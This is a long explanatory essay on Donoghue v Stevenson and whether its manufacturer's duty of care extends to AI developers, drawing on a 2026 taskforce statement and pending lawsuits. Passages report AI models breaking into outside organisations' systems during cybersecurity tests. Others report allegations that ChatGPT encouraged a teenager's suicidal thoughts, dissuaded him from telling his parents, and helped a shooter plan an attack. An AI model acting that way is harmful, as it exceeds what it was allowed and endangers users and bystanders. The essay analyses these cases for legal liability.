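# Donoghue v Stevenson (1932) as a precedent for the liability of AI developers

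## What the House of Lords decided in 1932

The modern law of negligence in the United Kingdom and most of the common-law world grew from *Donoghue v Stevenson*. Negligence is the civil wrong of causing harm by breaching a legal duty to take reasonable care. The case settled that a manufacturer can owe this duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract. Lawyers now ask whether the same reasoning covers companies that develop AI systems. The answer depends largely on which part of the reasoning they apply, because the three judges in the majority gave different grounds. Lord Atkin, the best known of the three, stated the duty twice, once very widely and once quite narrowly.

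### The facts, which no court ever found

This account comes from May Donoghue's written claim, as printed in the law report of the House of Lords case *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932). On the evening of 26 August 1928, a friend bought Donoghue ice cream and a bottle of ginger beer at the Wellmeadow Café in Paisley, near Glasgow. The bottle was made of dark opaque glass and had a metal cap, and its label gave the name and address of the maker, David Stevenson. The café owner poured some of the ginger beer over the ice cream, and Donoghue drank some. When her friend poured out the rest, a decomposed snail floated out. Donoghue said she suffered shock and severe gastro-enteritis, and in April 1929 she sued Stevenson for £500. According to her, he left washed bottles where snails could get at them and had no proper system for inspecting them before filling them.

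Donoghue had no contract with anyone, because her friend had bought the drink from the café. Stevenson argued that even if every word of her claim were true, it gave her no right to sue him, and the Scottish courts considered that legal question before hearing any evidence. The first judge allowed the claim to proceed. On appeal, three of the four judges dismissed it, following the same court's 1929 decision about a mouse in a ginger beer bottle. Donoghue then appealed as a pauper to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Counsel on both sides agreed that Scots and English law were the same on the point. On 26 May 1932 the Lords ruled for her by three votes to two.

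Donoghue had won only the chance to prove her case, and it never went to trial. Stevenson died that November, two months before the trial date, and his executors settled. The ICLR's *The Snail and the Ginger Beer* (2010), a lecture by Matthew Chapman, reports differing accounts of the sum, which put it at £100, £200 or the full £500. Lord Carloway, writing as Scotland's most senior judge in the conference papers of Bonython, Boonzaier and colleagues (2022), *Donoghue v Stevenson*, gives £200, or about £15,000 in today's money. Chapman also rejects a story, told by an appeal judge in a wartime speech to law students, that a trial took place and found there was no snail. Stevenson's own barrister corrected the story in a private letter of 1942. The Lords ruled on assumed facts and no witness ever gave evidence, so it remains unknown whether there was a snail in the bottle.

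### The rule before 1932

For most of the previous century, a person injured by a badly made article could not normally sue its maker without a contract. The leading authority was *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842). Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply a mail-coach and keep it in safe condition. Winterbottom, who drove the coach for a different contractor, was hurt when it gave way because of a hidden defect and he fell. The court held that only a party to Wright's contract could complain of its breach. Baron Alderson, one of the judges, warned that if the courts went one step beyond the contracting parties, there was no reason not to go fifty.

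Lawyers recognised two exceptions. A maker or supplier could owe a duty to strangers if the product was dangerous in itself, such as a loaded gun or a poison, or if the maker knew that a defect had made an ordinary product dangerous. Ginger beer is not dangerous in itself, and nobody suggested that Stevenson knew about the snail. Donoghue's best precedent was an 1869 case about a hairwash that injured the buyer's wife, but later judges had declined to follow it.

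Lord Atkin and Lord Macmillan distinguished *Winterbottom* by looking at what the driver had pleaded. He relied only on the duty in Wright's contract, so the case decided who may enforce a contract and left open who may sue for carelessness. Lord Macmillan thought that earlier judges had confused two sound principles. A consumer who relies on the maker's contract with the shopkeeper is a stranger to it and needs an exception, but that contract is irrelevant to a claim based on the maker's carelessness. He saw nothing odd in the same facts giving one person a claim in contract and another a claim in negligence. Lord Tomlin, dissenting, pointed out that the driver had accused Wright of acting "improperly and negligently". But the driver was complaining that Wright had neglected his contract, so the majority seem to have been right on this point.

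### Lord Atkin's two statements of the duty

Lord Atkin thought that the various situations in which courts had found a duty must have something in common, and his account of it is now called the neighbour principle. The moral rule that you must love your neighbour becomes, in law, a rule that you must not injure your neighbour. You must therefore take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that you can foresee would be likely to injure your neighbour. Your neighbours are people "so closely and directly affected" by your act that you ought to have them in mind when you act. He tied this to proximity, by which he meant a close and direct relationship, not just physical nearness.

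Nothing in that is about manufacturers, or even about products. At the end of his speech, though, Lord Atkin told the House of Lords what it would be affirming if it agreed with him, and this was much narrower. A manufacturer owes the consumer a duty of reasonable care on these conditions:

1. It makes products and sells them.
2. It sells them in a form which shows that it means them to reach the final consumer as they left its hands.
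3. There is no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination, that is, of a check by someone between the maker and the person harmed.
4. It knows that a lack of reasonable care in preparing or packing them will result in injury.
5. The injury is to the consumer's life or property.

He relied heavily on the third condition to explain the older cases. In one, a railway company owed no duty to workmen injured by a coal wagon with a defective brake, because it had handed the wagon on to a second company that had ample opportunity to inspect it. In another, from 1929, a stevedore firm owed a duty to dockside porters because they had no chance to examine the rope slings it supplied. He never said how good an examination has to be, but when he first framed the question he referred to circumstances that prevent people from "discovering by inspection any defect", which suggests that a check counts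 only if it could have shown the fault. The fifth condition excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

Lord Atkin gave little weight to the old category of things dangerous in themselves. He said that the nature of a thing might call for more care and widen the circle of people to whom its maker owed that care, but that it should not decide whether a duty existed.

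A precedent binds later courts only as to the reasoning needed for the result, and where several judges form the majority, they must share that reasoning. Chapman notes in the ICLR lecture that neither of the other two majority judges mentioned the neighbour principle or anything much like it. He doubts that it was ever strictly part of the decision, though he accepts that it is the reason anyone still talks about the case. That seems right, and it matters to anyone who wants to apply the case to a new kind of situation. The Lords' decision established the manufacturer's duty, and the neighbour principle is one judge's explanation of that duty, which later courts chose to build on.

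### The other two judges in the majority

Lord Thankerton accepted that a manufacturer ordinarily owes a consumer no duty unless there is some special relationship between them. He found one here because Stevenson, by sealing an opaque bottle, had deliberately prevented anyone who handled it on the way from interfering with the drink or examining it. Stevenson had thereby "brought himself into direct relationship with the consumer", who was entitled to rely on his diligence. Lord Thankerton compared an earlier claim against a grocer over tinned salmon, which failed because the grocer could not have examined the fish without opening the tin and spoiling it. He said he would be sorry if a manufacturer's care in keeping the grocer out relieved the grocer of responsibility without placing any on the manufacturer.

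Control was central to Lord Macmillan's reasoning. He wrote the other famous line in the case, "The categories of negligence are never closed", but the duty he described was modest. A person who makes food and drink for profit, to be consumed by the public in the form in which he issues it, owes care to those he intends to consume it. Much can happen to goods once they have passed into other hands, so Lord Macmillan thought it might be a good general rule to regard "responsibility as ceasing when control ceases". He took the same view of goods that pass through someone with the means and opportunity to examine them before reissuing them. But the maker of a sealed bottle kept effective control until the consumer opened it. He said that Donoghue still had to prove the maker had been careless.

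A claimant would have trouble with all three judges, for different reasons, if the product reached her unsealed, altered or already checked. Lord Atkin would ask whether anyone could reasonably have examined it before then, Lord Thankerton whether the maker had chosen to stop others from getting at it, and Lord Macmillan whether the maker still controlled it.

### The dissents

Lord Buckmaster accepted that old principles can apply to new conditions, but he thought judges could not add to those principles because a deserving case fell outside them. He also thought the majority's limits would not hold, asking, "If one step, why not fifty?" In his view, if a maker owes a duty apart from contract, it must cover every article and everyone who lawfully uses it. The duty could not be confined to food or sealed containers, since whether a buyer could inspect the goods is a question for the law of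 sale. He argued that the majority's reasoning would also extend beyond goods, making a builder liable if his bad work brought a ceiling down on the occupier, although English law imposed no such liability.

A practical fear lay behind the logic. Lord Buckmaster adopted the words of a Scottish judge in the mouse case, who thought it "little short of outrageous" to make a firm that sold all over Scotland answerable to the public for the contents of every bottle. Such a firm would face claims "which they could not possibly investigate or answer". By the time a complaint arrives, the drink is gone and other people have handled the bottle.

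Lord Tomlin agreed. He thought it logically impossible to stop short of a duty on every manufacturer or repairer towards every legitimate user, and that the sealed container mattered only because it might make carelessness easier to prove. To show where such a duty would lead, he borrowed an example from the defendant's counsel in *Winterbottom*, who had said that if the driver's argument were sound, every victim of a recent, terrible accident on the Versailles railway could sue the maker of the defective axle.

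The majority answered some of these objections. Lord Macmillan said that the standard of care need not be set too high and that some injuries would be too remote. Lord Atkin observed that without a duty on the maker, the poisoned guest had no remedy against anyone, since the shopkeeper had not been careless and had sold her nothing. To a modern reader, the railway axle example sounds more like an argument for the majority than against it. But the dissenters were right on the narrower point that the rule could not stay confined to bottles and tins.

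### The American car

The judges also argued over *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), from New York's highest court. MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer. One of its wooden wheels broke up, the car collapsed, and he was injured. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick liable even though it had no contract with MacPherson. He reasoned that the old exception for dangerous things covers anything reasonably certain to endanger life and limb if negligently made. A manufacturer must make such a thing carefully if it also knows that people other than the purchaser will use it "without new tests". Buick's defence would have limited its duty to the dealer, who almost certainly would not drive the car.

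Lord Buckmaster dismissed MacPherson v Buick Motor Co as a foreign decision resting on the view that a car is a dangerous article. Lord Macmillan quoted it at length. Lord Atkin said that Cardozo had stated the principles as he would wish to state them himself, but he left open whether they would produce the same result on the same facts in Britain. The immediate purchaser might have an opportunity to examine the car in the ordinary course of business, and the relationship between maker and driver might then be too distant for a duty. On that view, a duty is harder to establish for a car than for a bottle because the car can be examined.

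### How courts find a duty today

The neighbour principle was later applied to houses, as Lord Buckmaster had predicted. Some forty years later, as Mike French recounts in the volume by Bonython and colleagues, the English Court of Appeal used it to hold a local council liable to a house-owner because the council's surveyor had carelessly approved the foundations. In *Anns v Merton* (1978) the Lords went further and laid down a two-stage test for every situation. Foreseeable harm created a duty on the face of it, and the court then asked whether a policy reason ruled it out. Claims multiplied, many of them for pure economic loss, and over the next decade the courts retreated from the test.

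The retreat led to the House of Lords' *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had relied on a company's audited accounts when buying its shares, then took the company over and claimed that the auditors had been careless. The Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care as an investor. Lord Bridge said that a duty requires foreseeable damage, proximity, and that it be "fair, just and reasonable" to impose one. For years lawyers treated these requirements as a three-part test, although he had called the last two little more than "convenient labels" and said that the law should develop step by step from established categories.

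In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), the UK Supreme Court ended the use of the three-part *Caparo* test. Elizabeth Robinson, aged 76, was walking down a shopping street in Huddersfield when police officers struggling with a suspected drug dealer fell on top of her. The Court of Appeal applied the test and found no duty, but Lord Reed said that there was no such test. Where earlier cases have settled that a duty exists, a court applies them without reconsidering whether the duty is fair, and he listed the duty of manufacturers to consumers among the settled ones. In a new kind of case, the court looks for the closest analogies by working out which features of the earlier cases were legally significant. It then weighs the reasons for and against liability, taking into account the need to keep the law coherent. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) notes that two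 of the five judges, Lords Mance and Hughes, reached the same result by different reasoning.

Lord Reed also restated a limit on liability that applies to everyone, including public bodies and private firms. The law distinguishes between causing harm by a positive act and failing to stop somebody else from causing it, and a person who only fails to stop it is usually not liable. Exceptions include cases where the defendant created the danger, had a special level of control over it, or took on responsibility for protecting the victim.

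That is the law in the United Kingdom. Canada, Australia and Singapore inherited Donoghue v Stevenson, but their courts use their own tests for a duty of care.

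## The case for holding AI developers to a manufacturer's duty

The simplest argument for extending the manufacturer's duty to AI developers is that an AI system resembles Stevenson's bottle of ginger beer. The developer sells the system for profit to people it expects to rely on it. Those people cannot inspect the training data or follow the computation behind an answer, just as Donoghue could not see through the bottle's dark glass. People who hold this view conclude that AI developers should owe their users the same duty of care that Stevenson owed Donoghue.

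One difference is that an AI system's output is visible. A doctor can read the tool's report, and a chatbot's user can read the whole answer. But reading an answer often won't show that it is wrong, so reading it may not count as an examination in Lord Atkin's sense. Donoghue also saw the snail, but only after she had drunk some of the ginger beer. The analogy is strongest where the person relying on a system has no practical way to tell a good answer from a bad one, and weaker where that person is an expert with time to check.

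### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) statement, published on 7 July 2026, is the nearest thing this position has to official support. The taskforce is an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology. The Ministry of Justice supports it and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2026), where one of the statement's six drafters practises. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that advised the drafters, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the work began in December 2024, when the taskforce set up a subcommittee to ask whether English law gives adequate redress for harm caused by AI. The taskforce consulted the public on a draft from 14 January to 13 February 2026 (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified?*).

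The statement does not bind any court. Whittaker describes it as a practical account of how existing principles apply to AI, not as legal advice or a proposal for reform. It covers unintended harm and leaves out some fields, such as data protection and intellectual property. But judges may well follow it, because English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider.

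The taskforce found "no conceptual reason" not to apply the ordinary law of negligence to harm from AI failures (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, 2026). The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain. Negligence would then matter mainly to people who, like Donoghue, have no contract with the company they blame.

This conclusion means only that the involvement of AI does not put a claim outside the law of negligence. A claimant must still show that a particular developer owed her a duty. The taskforce's job is to promote English law, so it was also unlikely to conclude that English law was inadequate. Its worked examples are more useful than its general conclusion because they show which parties might owe duties, to whom, and what those duties might be.

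### A scan read with AI

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that marks suspicious areas on scans, and both the tool and the radiologist miss a tumour. According to the taskforce's analysis, as summarised in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether or not she uses AI. Using the tool changes what counts as taking care.

The application developer, the company that turned a model into a tool for reading scans, may also owe the patient a duty. According to the taskforce, it may do so if it knew or should have known that errors in the output were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. The requirement that errors be hard to detect is in effect Lord Atkin's condition on intermediate examination. The radiologist examines the tool's output before it affects the patient, but her check should protect the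 developer only if it could be expected to catch the error.

The taskforce cites *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995) here (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). In that case, Canada's Supreme Court held a maker of breast implants liable because it had not adequately warned the surgeon that the implants might rupture. The surgeon's involvement did not relieve the maker of liability, since he could pass on only the risks he knew about.

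In one respect the taskforce requires more of a claimant than Lord Atkin did. Under his conditions, Stevenson had to know only that carelessness in preparing the drink would injure someone, not that snails were likely to get into his bottles.

The patient would also have to prove that the developer was careless. Nobody writes out the rules a machine-learning system uses to read a scan, so the taskforce expects courts to examine what data the developer used for training and how it tested the results. Donoghue's claim similarly challenged Stevenson's system for handling bottles. Mandagere adds that the claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure very hard to predict.

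Some patients will have no good claim against the doctor. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes a clinician who reasonably relies on a tool that turns out to be wrong. The clinician was not careless, so the patient has to consider suing the tool's developer or supplier instead. Donoghue was in much the same position, because the café owner had not been careless either.

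A hospital patient may also be able to sue the NHS trust, the public body that runs the hospital. The trust owes its patients a non-delegable duty, which means it stays responsible for how others do the work it gives them. The taskforce, which added this point after the consultation, thinks the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect in the tool, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide. A&O Shearman notes that the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step to keep the patient safe.

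The trust could then try to recover some of the money from the developer. It might have a contract in which the developer promised to cover such losses. Otherwise it could seek a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which allows a person liable for damage to claim a share from anyone else liable for the same damage. To use the Act, the trust would have to show that the developer was liable to the patient. Even after the trust had compensated her, therefore, a court might have to decide whether the developer had owed her a duty.

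### Control after release

Lord Macmillan's reasoning about control fits many AI systems better than it fitted ginger beer. Stevenson controlled a bottle's contents only by sealing it, and he could do nothing about the bottle once it had left his premises. The developer of a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer owns or rents, keeps much more control because it can monitor how people use the model, change its behaviour for everyone at once, or withdraw it. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up most of this control.

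The argument from control is probably the best one for saying that AI developers are in a weaker position than Stevenson was, but it has a logical gap. A rule that responsibility ends when control ends does not imply that responsibility lasts as long as control does, and Lord Macmillan used the idea to limit the duty. Still, modern law sometimes treats control as a reason to impose a duty, as one of Lord Reed's exceptions in *Robinson* shows.

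The taskforce also suggests that an application developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has previously sent out updates to deal with risks of harm. It relies on the Court of Appeal's decision in *Tulip v Van der Laan* (2023), usually known as *Tulip Trading*. Tulip said it had lost access to its bitcoin through theft and wanted the developers of the bitcoin software to write code that would let it recover the coins. The first judge ruled that the claim had no realistic prospect of success. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because the developers exercised real control over the software by fixing its bugs.

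*Tulip Trading* supports the taskforce's point only loosely. The court decided that there was a serious issue to be tried, and SCL's *Court of Appeal upholds appeal regarding fiduciary duties of developers* records that the court expressly did not conclude that any duty existed. The main duty in dispute was also a fiduciary duty, which requires loyalty to someone whose property or affairs you look after and is different from a duty to take care not to injure people.

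A practical objection is that if fixing a fault makes a developer more likely to owe a duty, developers seem to have a legal incentive to leave faults alone. A&O Shearman raises this worry but thinks other pressures will probably outweigh it. Withholding a fix makes injuries, and so claims, more likely, and if a court finds a duty on other grounds, the failure to update may itself be the breach. This reply applies only to developers that think they might owe a duty anyway, but after the taskforce's statement few makers of specialised tools can be sure they owe none.

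### How much risk an agent takes

An AI agent carries out tasks such as booking travel or investing money with little supervision, and it often has to choose between a safe option and a risky one. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) use *Donoghue v Stevenson* to argue that developers owe users a duty of care over how much risk an agent takes. Their argument, developed with funding from OpenAI, is about moral duties. They quote the neighbour principle because they find it morally intuitive that anyone who offers a consumer a product must act with care towards that person.

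Two people can agree about the odds and the rewards and still choose differently. For example, two diners may both much prefer a fashionable restaurant where they have an even chance of getting a table. One takes the chance, and the other books a table somewhere mediocre. An AI agent acting for either diner needs some attitude to risk, and the developer will often set it.

Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that AI agents complicate the comparison with ordinary products. The agent's decision comes between the developer and the harm, so the relationship between developer and user is less close. People also disagree about what counts as harm. On one view, an agent harms a user whenever it takes risks she would not endorse, so the developer has to match the agent to her preferences. On another, it harms her only if it causes a loss or exposes her to danger.

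The paper argues that developers must test thoroughly how their agents handle risk before releasing them. It compares a negligent developer to a driver who has never had the brakes checked, and a reckless one to a driver who knows the brakes are bad. It also argues that developers should give users the test results, so that users can choose between cautious and bold versions and take some responsibility for the choice. Even then there may be limits, and the paper raises the question of whether a developer should offer a financial assistant that might put all of a client's money into lottery tickets. It also questions making agents cautious by default when the user's wishes are unknown, as many people would, because an overly cautious agent misses gains its user would have wanted.

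This is a persuasive account of what a careful developer would do, but much of it would be hard to enforce through the manufacturer's duty, because most of the examples involve lost money and Lord Atkin's rule covered only injury to life or property. The duty would fit better where a bad attitude to risk could hurt somebody, as with the speed settings of a self-driving car.

### People who never used the system

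As Lord Atkin worded it, the manufacturer's duty protects the consumer, and Donoghue was one because she drank the ginger beer. Someone hurt by another person's AI system would have to rely on the wider neighbour principle, which does not require the victim to have bought or used anything. The Supreme Court, for example, held the police liable to Elizabeth Robinson, who was only walking down a street.

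The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. (A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI tool in its own work or offers it to the public.) The taskforce's statement, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, does not limit liability to harm suffered by users.

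What a developer should foresee depends partly on what has already happened. In 2026, AI models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into the real systems of outside organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes the cases involving Anthropic's own models. A developer that now runs such a test without making sure the model is cut off from the internet could hardly call a break-in unforeseeable, even if it could not have guessed which organisation would suffer. This probably applies to Anthropic's competitors as well as to Anthropic, since the incidents are public.

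The victim would have to prove more than foreseeability. The developer in such a test has sold nothing, so the manufacturer's duty does not fit, and the victim would have to show that it was close enough to the developer to be owed a duty, despite being a stranger on the internet. If its only loss was the cost of investigating the break-in, it would also face the courts' reluctance to compensate pure economic loss.

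### The first claims in court

In the best-known claim by a user's family, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in the California Superior Court in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of their son Adam by encouraging his suicidal thoughts, informing him about methods and dissuading him from telling his parents. Mandagere summarises the duty they assert as one to put security measures in place to protect vulnerable users. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines bring claims for defective design and failure to warn, each in both negligence and strict liability.

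OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT was to blame. It said that ChatGPT had advised Adam more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the family's lawyer, who replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The case was ongoing in July 2026.

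If the Raines prove what they allege, their case is closer to *Donoghue* than the radiology example is. OpenAI trained the model, built the application and supplied it directly to Adam, with no doctor or other company in between to check what it produced. If the argument about terms of use amounts to saying that the user was partly at fault, it would also have less force in England, where partial fault can reduce damages but cannot defeat a claim. A Californian ruling would not bind a British court, but two of the majority judges in 1932 drew on *MacPherson v Buick*, an American case that did not bind them either.

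Bystanders brought the main Commonwealth claim, in Canada. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then shot six people dead at a school before killing herself. A month later, the family of Maya Gebala, a girl who survived with a severe brain injury, sued OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. Tumbler RidgeLines' *Cia, Maya and Dalia file lawsuit against OpenAI, makers of ChatGPT* sets out their allegations that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence in 2025, that human moderators recommended telling the police, that the company's leaders refused and only banned the account, and that the shooter then opened another. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has said that it considered alerting the police but did not.

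The family pleads that OpenAI knowingly let ChatGPT act as a kind of therapist to the shooter and therefore owed a duty to report clear and imminent risks of serious harm to people identifiable from the chats. This differs from the manufacturer's duty because it concerns a failure to stop somebody else, so the family would need to bring it within an exception such as control or an assumed responsibility. OpenAI's power to read and flag chats and ban users helps the family argue control. The family also alleges that ChatGPT gave the shooter information and help in planning the attack. That allegation looks more like a complaint about a dangerous product.

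On 29 April 2026 lawyers for the victims also filed seven lawsuits in federal court in California, partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering and does not let the murdered children's estates claim damages from OpenAI, CP24 (2026) reported. By September there were 37 claims, and the province of British Columbia then filed its own, alleging negligence and unsafe design.

OpenAI has asked the Californian court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the province's courts and jurors are "best suited" to questions of British Columbia law. In September the parties were still disputing where the cases should be heard, and there had been no ruling on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. If OpenAI succeeds, that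 question will go to Canadian judges, whose law of negligence descends from *Donoghue v Stevenson*.

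## The case for stopping the duty short of general-purpose model developers

Stevenson knew what people would do with his ginger beer, and it reached Donoghue as he had bottled it. A company that trains a general-purpose AI model for others to build on often doesn't know what its customers will use the model for or how they will change it. Opponents of extending the duty to these companies argue that the known use and the unchanged product both mattered to the result in 1932. On their view, the case helps a claimant against the maker of a finished AI tool, but rarely against the maker of the model inside it.

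A passage in Lord Atkin's 1932 judgment helps this argument. In 1883 the judge Lord Esher had tried to define when a supplier of goods owes care to strangers. He excluded goods supplied in circumstances where "it would be a chance by whom they would be used", and goods whose defects someone would probably be able to notice before use. Lord Atkin said this expressed the law of England, provided the relationship was close enough. He stressed that Lord Esher had in mind goods used at once, before they could change or anyone could reasonably inspect them. A model that thousands of companies license for different purposes does not easily fit that description.

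### What the taskforce concluded

According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce itself concludes only that a foundation model developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. Such a model has so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen the one that harmed her. But the developer may owe a duty where a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm, as Mandagere points out.

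This exemption is limited. An unforeseeable use would defeat most negligence claims, whoever the defendant was. "Insufficiently tested" presumably refers to testing by the company that chose the use, since a developer could hardly avoid a duty by neglecting its own tests. The exemption therefore doesn't cover the many uses that a developer can foresee. A developer cannot predict every question people will ask a model, but it knows that some will be about medicines. Whittaker calls the position of these developers "nuanced" and says it depends on whether they could foresee the particular use.

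A model's wide range of uses is therefore a weaker argument against a duty than it first appears. The better arguments are that other companies alter the model and that they have a chance to test it.

### A medicine-dosing tool

In a hypothetical case, a company licenses a general-purpose model and uses it to build a tool that reads patients' records and recommends doses of medicine. The model has a rare fault that sometimes makes it treat a child's weight in pounds as kilograms, which more than doubles the dose. A hospital buys the tool, a doctor follows one of these faulty recommendations, and a child is injured.

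Suppose the application developer wrote instructions for the model but left the model as delivered. The child's injury was physical, so it meets Lord Atkin's condition about the type of harm. Whether the model developer knew that carelessness would injure someone depends on what it knew about the dosing tool. The hardest condition for the child is that the maker must sell the product in a form that shows it intends the product to reach the consumer unchanged. A developer that licenses a model so that other companies can build things with it seems to intend the opposite.

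The child's lawyers could reply that although the product had changed by the time it reached her, the fault was still the same. If a miller carelessly let poison into flour, few people would excuse him because a baker had since turned it into bread. This reply seems good as long as the baker had no realistic way of finding the poison.

The application developer has a weaker argument than the model developer that it owes no duty. Lord Atkin discussed a 1913 case in which a ginger beer maker bought a bottle from another firm and filled it without checking it properly, and the bottle burst and injured a customer. The trial judge found for the ginger beer maker because it had not known of the defect, but Lord Atkin said he would have held that it owed the customer a duty. On that reasoning, a company that builds a dosing tool on someone else's model must take care to check the model. Lord Atkin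 did not say whether the bottle's maker also owed a duty.

Suppose the application developer retrained the model on the hospital's past prescriptions. Retraining changes the numbers inside a model and can add faults as well as remove them. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons has observed that other companies in the supply chain can affect a model's performance in ways its developer could not have predicted. Lord Macmillan required the injured person to prove that the defect was already there when the article left the defendant's hands. The child's experts could try to prove this by running the same prescriptions through the original and retrained models. If only the retrained model makes the mistake, her claim against the model developer should normally fail.

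Finally, suppose nobody altered the model but the hospital tested the tool carelessly, trying it on fifty old prescriptions instead of the planned 5,000 before starting to use it. Lord Atkin's rule helps the model developer here, because a reasonable possibility of examining the product counts even if nobody examined it. In the coal wagon case, it was enough that the second railway company had ample opportunity to inspect the brake. The child also has other people to sue, whereas Lord Atkin was troubled that Donoghue would have had no remedy against anyone but Stevenson.

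### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then run a copy, retrain it and pass it on. The developer may never learn who has the copies and cannot correct or withdraw them. Developers who publish weights therefore seem to have the strongest case for owing no duty.

A developer that gave its model away might add that Lord Atkin spoke of products that a manufacturer sells, but this argument is weak. Even Lord Buckmaster, who dissented, thought that if a duty existed independently of contract, it should not matter whether the maker sold the article or gave it away.

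The stronger argument is that others can alter a downloaded model, but its force depends on whether the particular copy was altered. A hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers might download a model and run it exactly as its developer published it. The developer's loss of control is not enough to rule out a duty either, because Stevenson could not alter a bottle after it left his premises. A developer that knows it will be unable to correct a fault later has more reason to look for faults before release. It would make more sense for courts to ask whether somebody altered the copy in a way that mattered than to exempt all downloadable models.

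### Faults that testing misses

A company that buys access to a model can test it thousands of times before selling anything built on it. The café owner in *Donoghue* could not open a bottle to check it and then sell it as sealed. This difference is the most practical argument for placing responsibility on the application developer and the hospital.

But tests reveal common faults much more easily than rare ones. Suppose the dosing mistake occurs once in every 20,000 prescriptions. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* randomly chosen tests is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)ⁿ. With 1,000 tests that is about 5 per cent, and a company would need about 60,000 tests to reach 95 per cent. Even the 5,000 tests the hospital planned would have had only a 22 per cent chance of revealing the fault, so the hospital's carelessness probably made no difference.

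A buyer's theoretical chance to remove a danger has not always protected the manufacturer from liability. In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1935), a man developed severe dermatitis from woollen underwear because the manufacturer had left an irritating chemical in the wool. The man could have washed the garments before wearing them, but the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Australia, held the manufacturer liable because nobody expected buyers to do so.

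AI developers expect their business customers to run tests, and many contracts could require it, but tests of a sensible size would still miss some faults. A company that can run a model but has no realistic way of finding a particular fault has not had a reasonable possibility of examining the model for that fault. If being able to run the model were enough, a developer would be better protected from liability the rarer and better hidden a defect was.

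Testing is much more likely to find the fault if the tester knows where to look. If the model gets one in ten of the records in pounds wrong, checking fifty of those records would almost certainly expose the fault. The model developer may already know from its own testing that those are the records to check.

### When a maker may rely on an expert

*Hollis v Dow Corning*, the Canadian breast implant case, is the most useful one on what a maker must tell the expert who stands between it and the person harmed. According to the law report's summary, reproduced in *Petitioner's Motion for Judicial Notice* (Esfandiari, Alarcon and Wisner, 2022), Dow Corning knew by 1979 that gel from a ruptured implant could cause harmful reactions. Its 1976 and 1979 warnings left out these effects and mentioned rupture only from "abnormal squeezing or trauma". It gave a fuller warning in 1985, two years after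 Susan Hollis received her implants.

The court accepted that a maker can sometimes discharge its duty by warning an expert, known as a learned intermediary, instead of the consumer. The rule covers highly technical products meant for use under expert supervision, and products whose users are unlikely to receive a warning directly from the maker. The court treated it as an application of the principle of intermediate examination. According to a summary on Case Brief Wiki, the maker can rely on the expert only if the expert's knowledge is close to its own. Dow Corning had not told the surgeon enough, and it lost by five votes to two.

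Dow Corning also argued that it had seen only a few "unexplained" ruptures and could not realistically have warned of them. According to the headnote to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Hollis v. Dow Corning Corp. et al* (1995), the majority answered that the company should have been concerned precisely because the ruptures were unexplained. It could have told surgeons that such ruptures had occurred and listed the possible side effects. It also could not escape liability by arguing that the surgeon might not have passed a warning on.

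This reasoning suits AI well, because developers often discover that a model fails without knowing why. Suppose the developer of the dosing model had noticed that it confused pounds with kilograms. If it told the application developer in enough detail to test for the fault, it could reasonably say that responsibility had passed to that company. If it kept the finding to itself, it should not be able to rely on that company's failure to find the fault. A general notice that the model can make mistakes would probably not help, since the majority thought general warnings rarely sufficed where ordinary use carries significant dangers. The duty to warn also continues after sale, so it covers faults discovered later.

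Still, *Hollis* does not bind British courts, and Dow Corning sold a medical product with one intended use. The case does not establish that the developer of a general-purpose model owes patients a duty.

### Deliberate misuse

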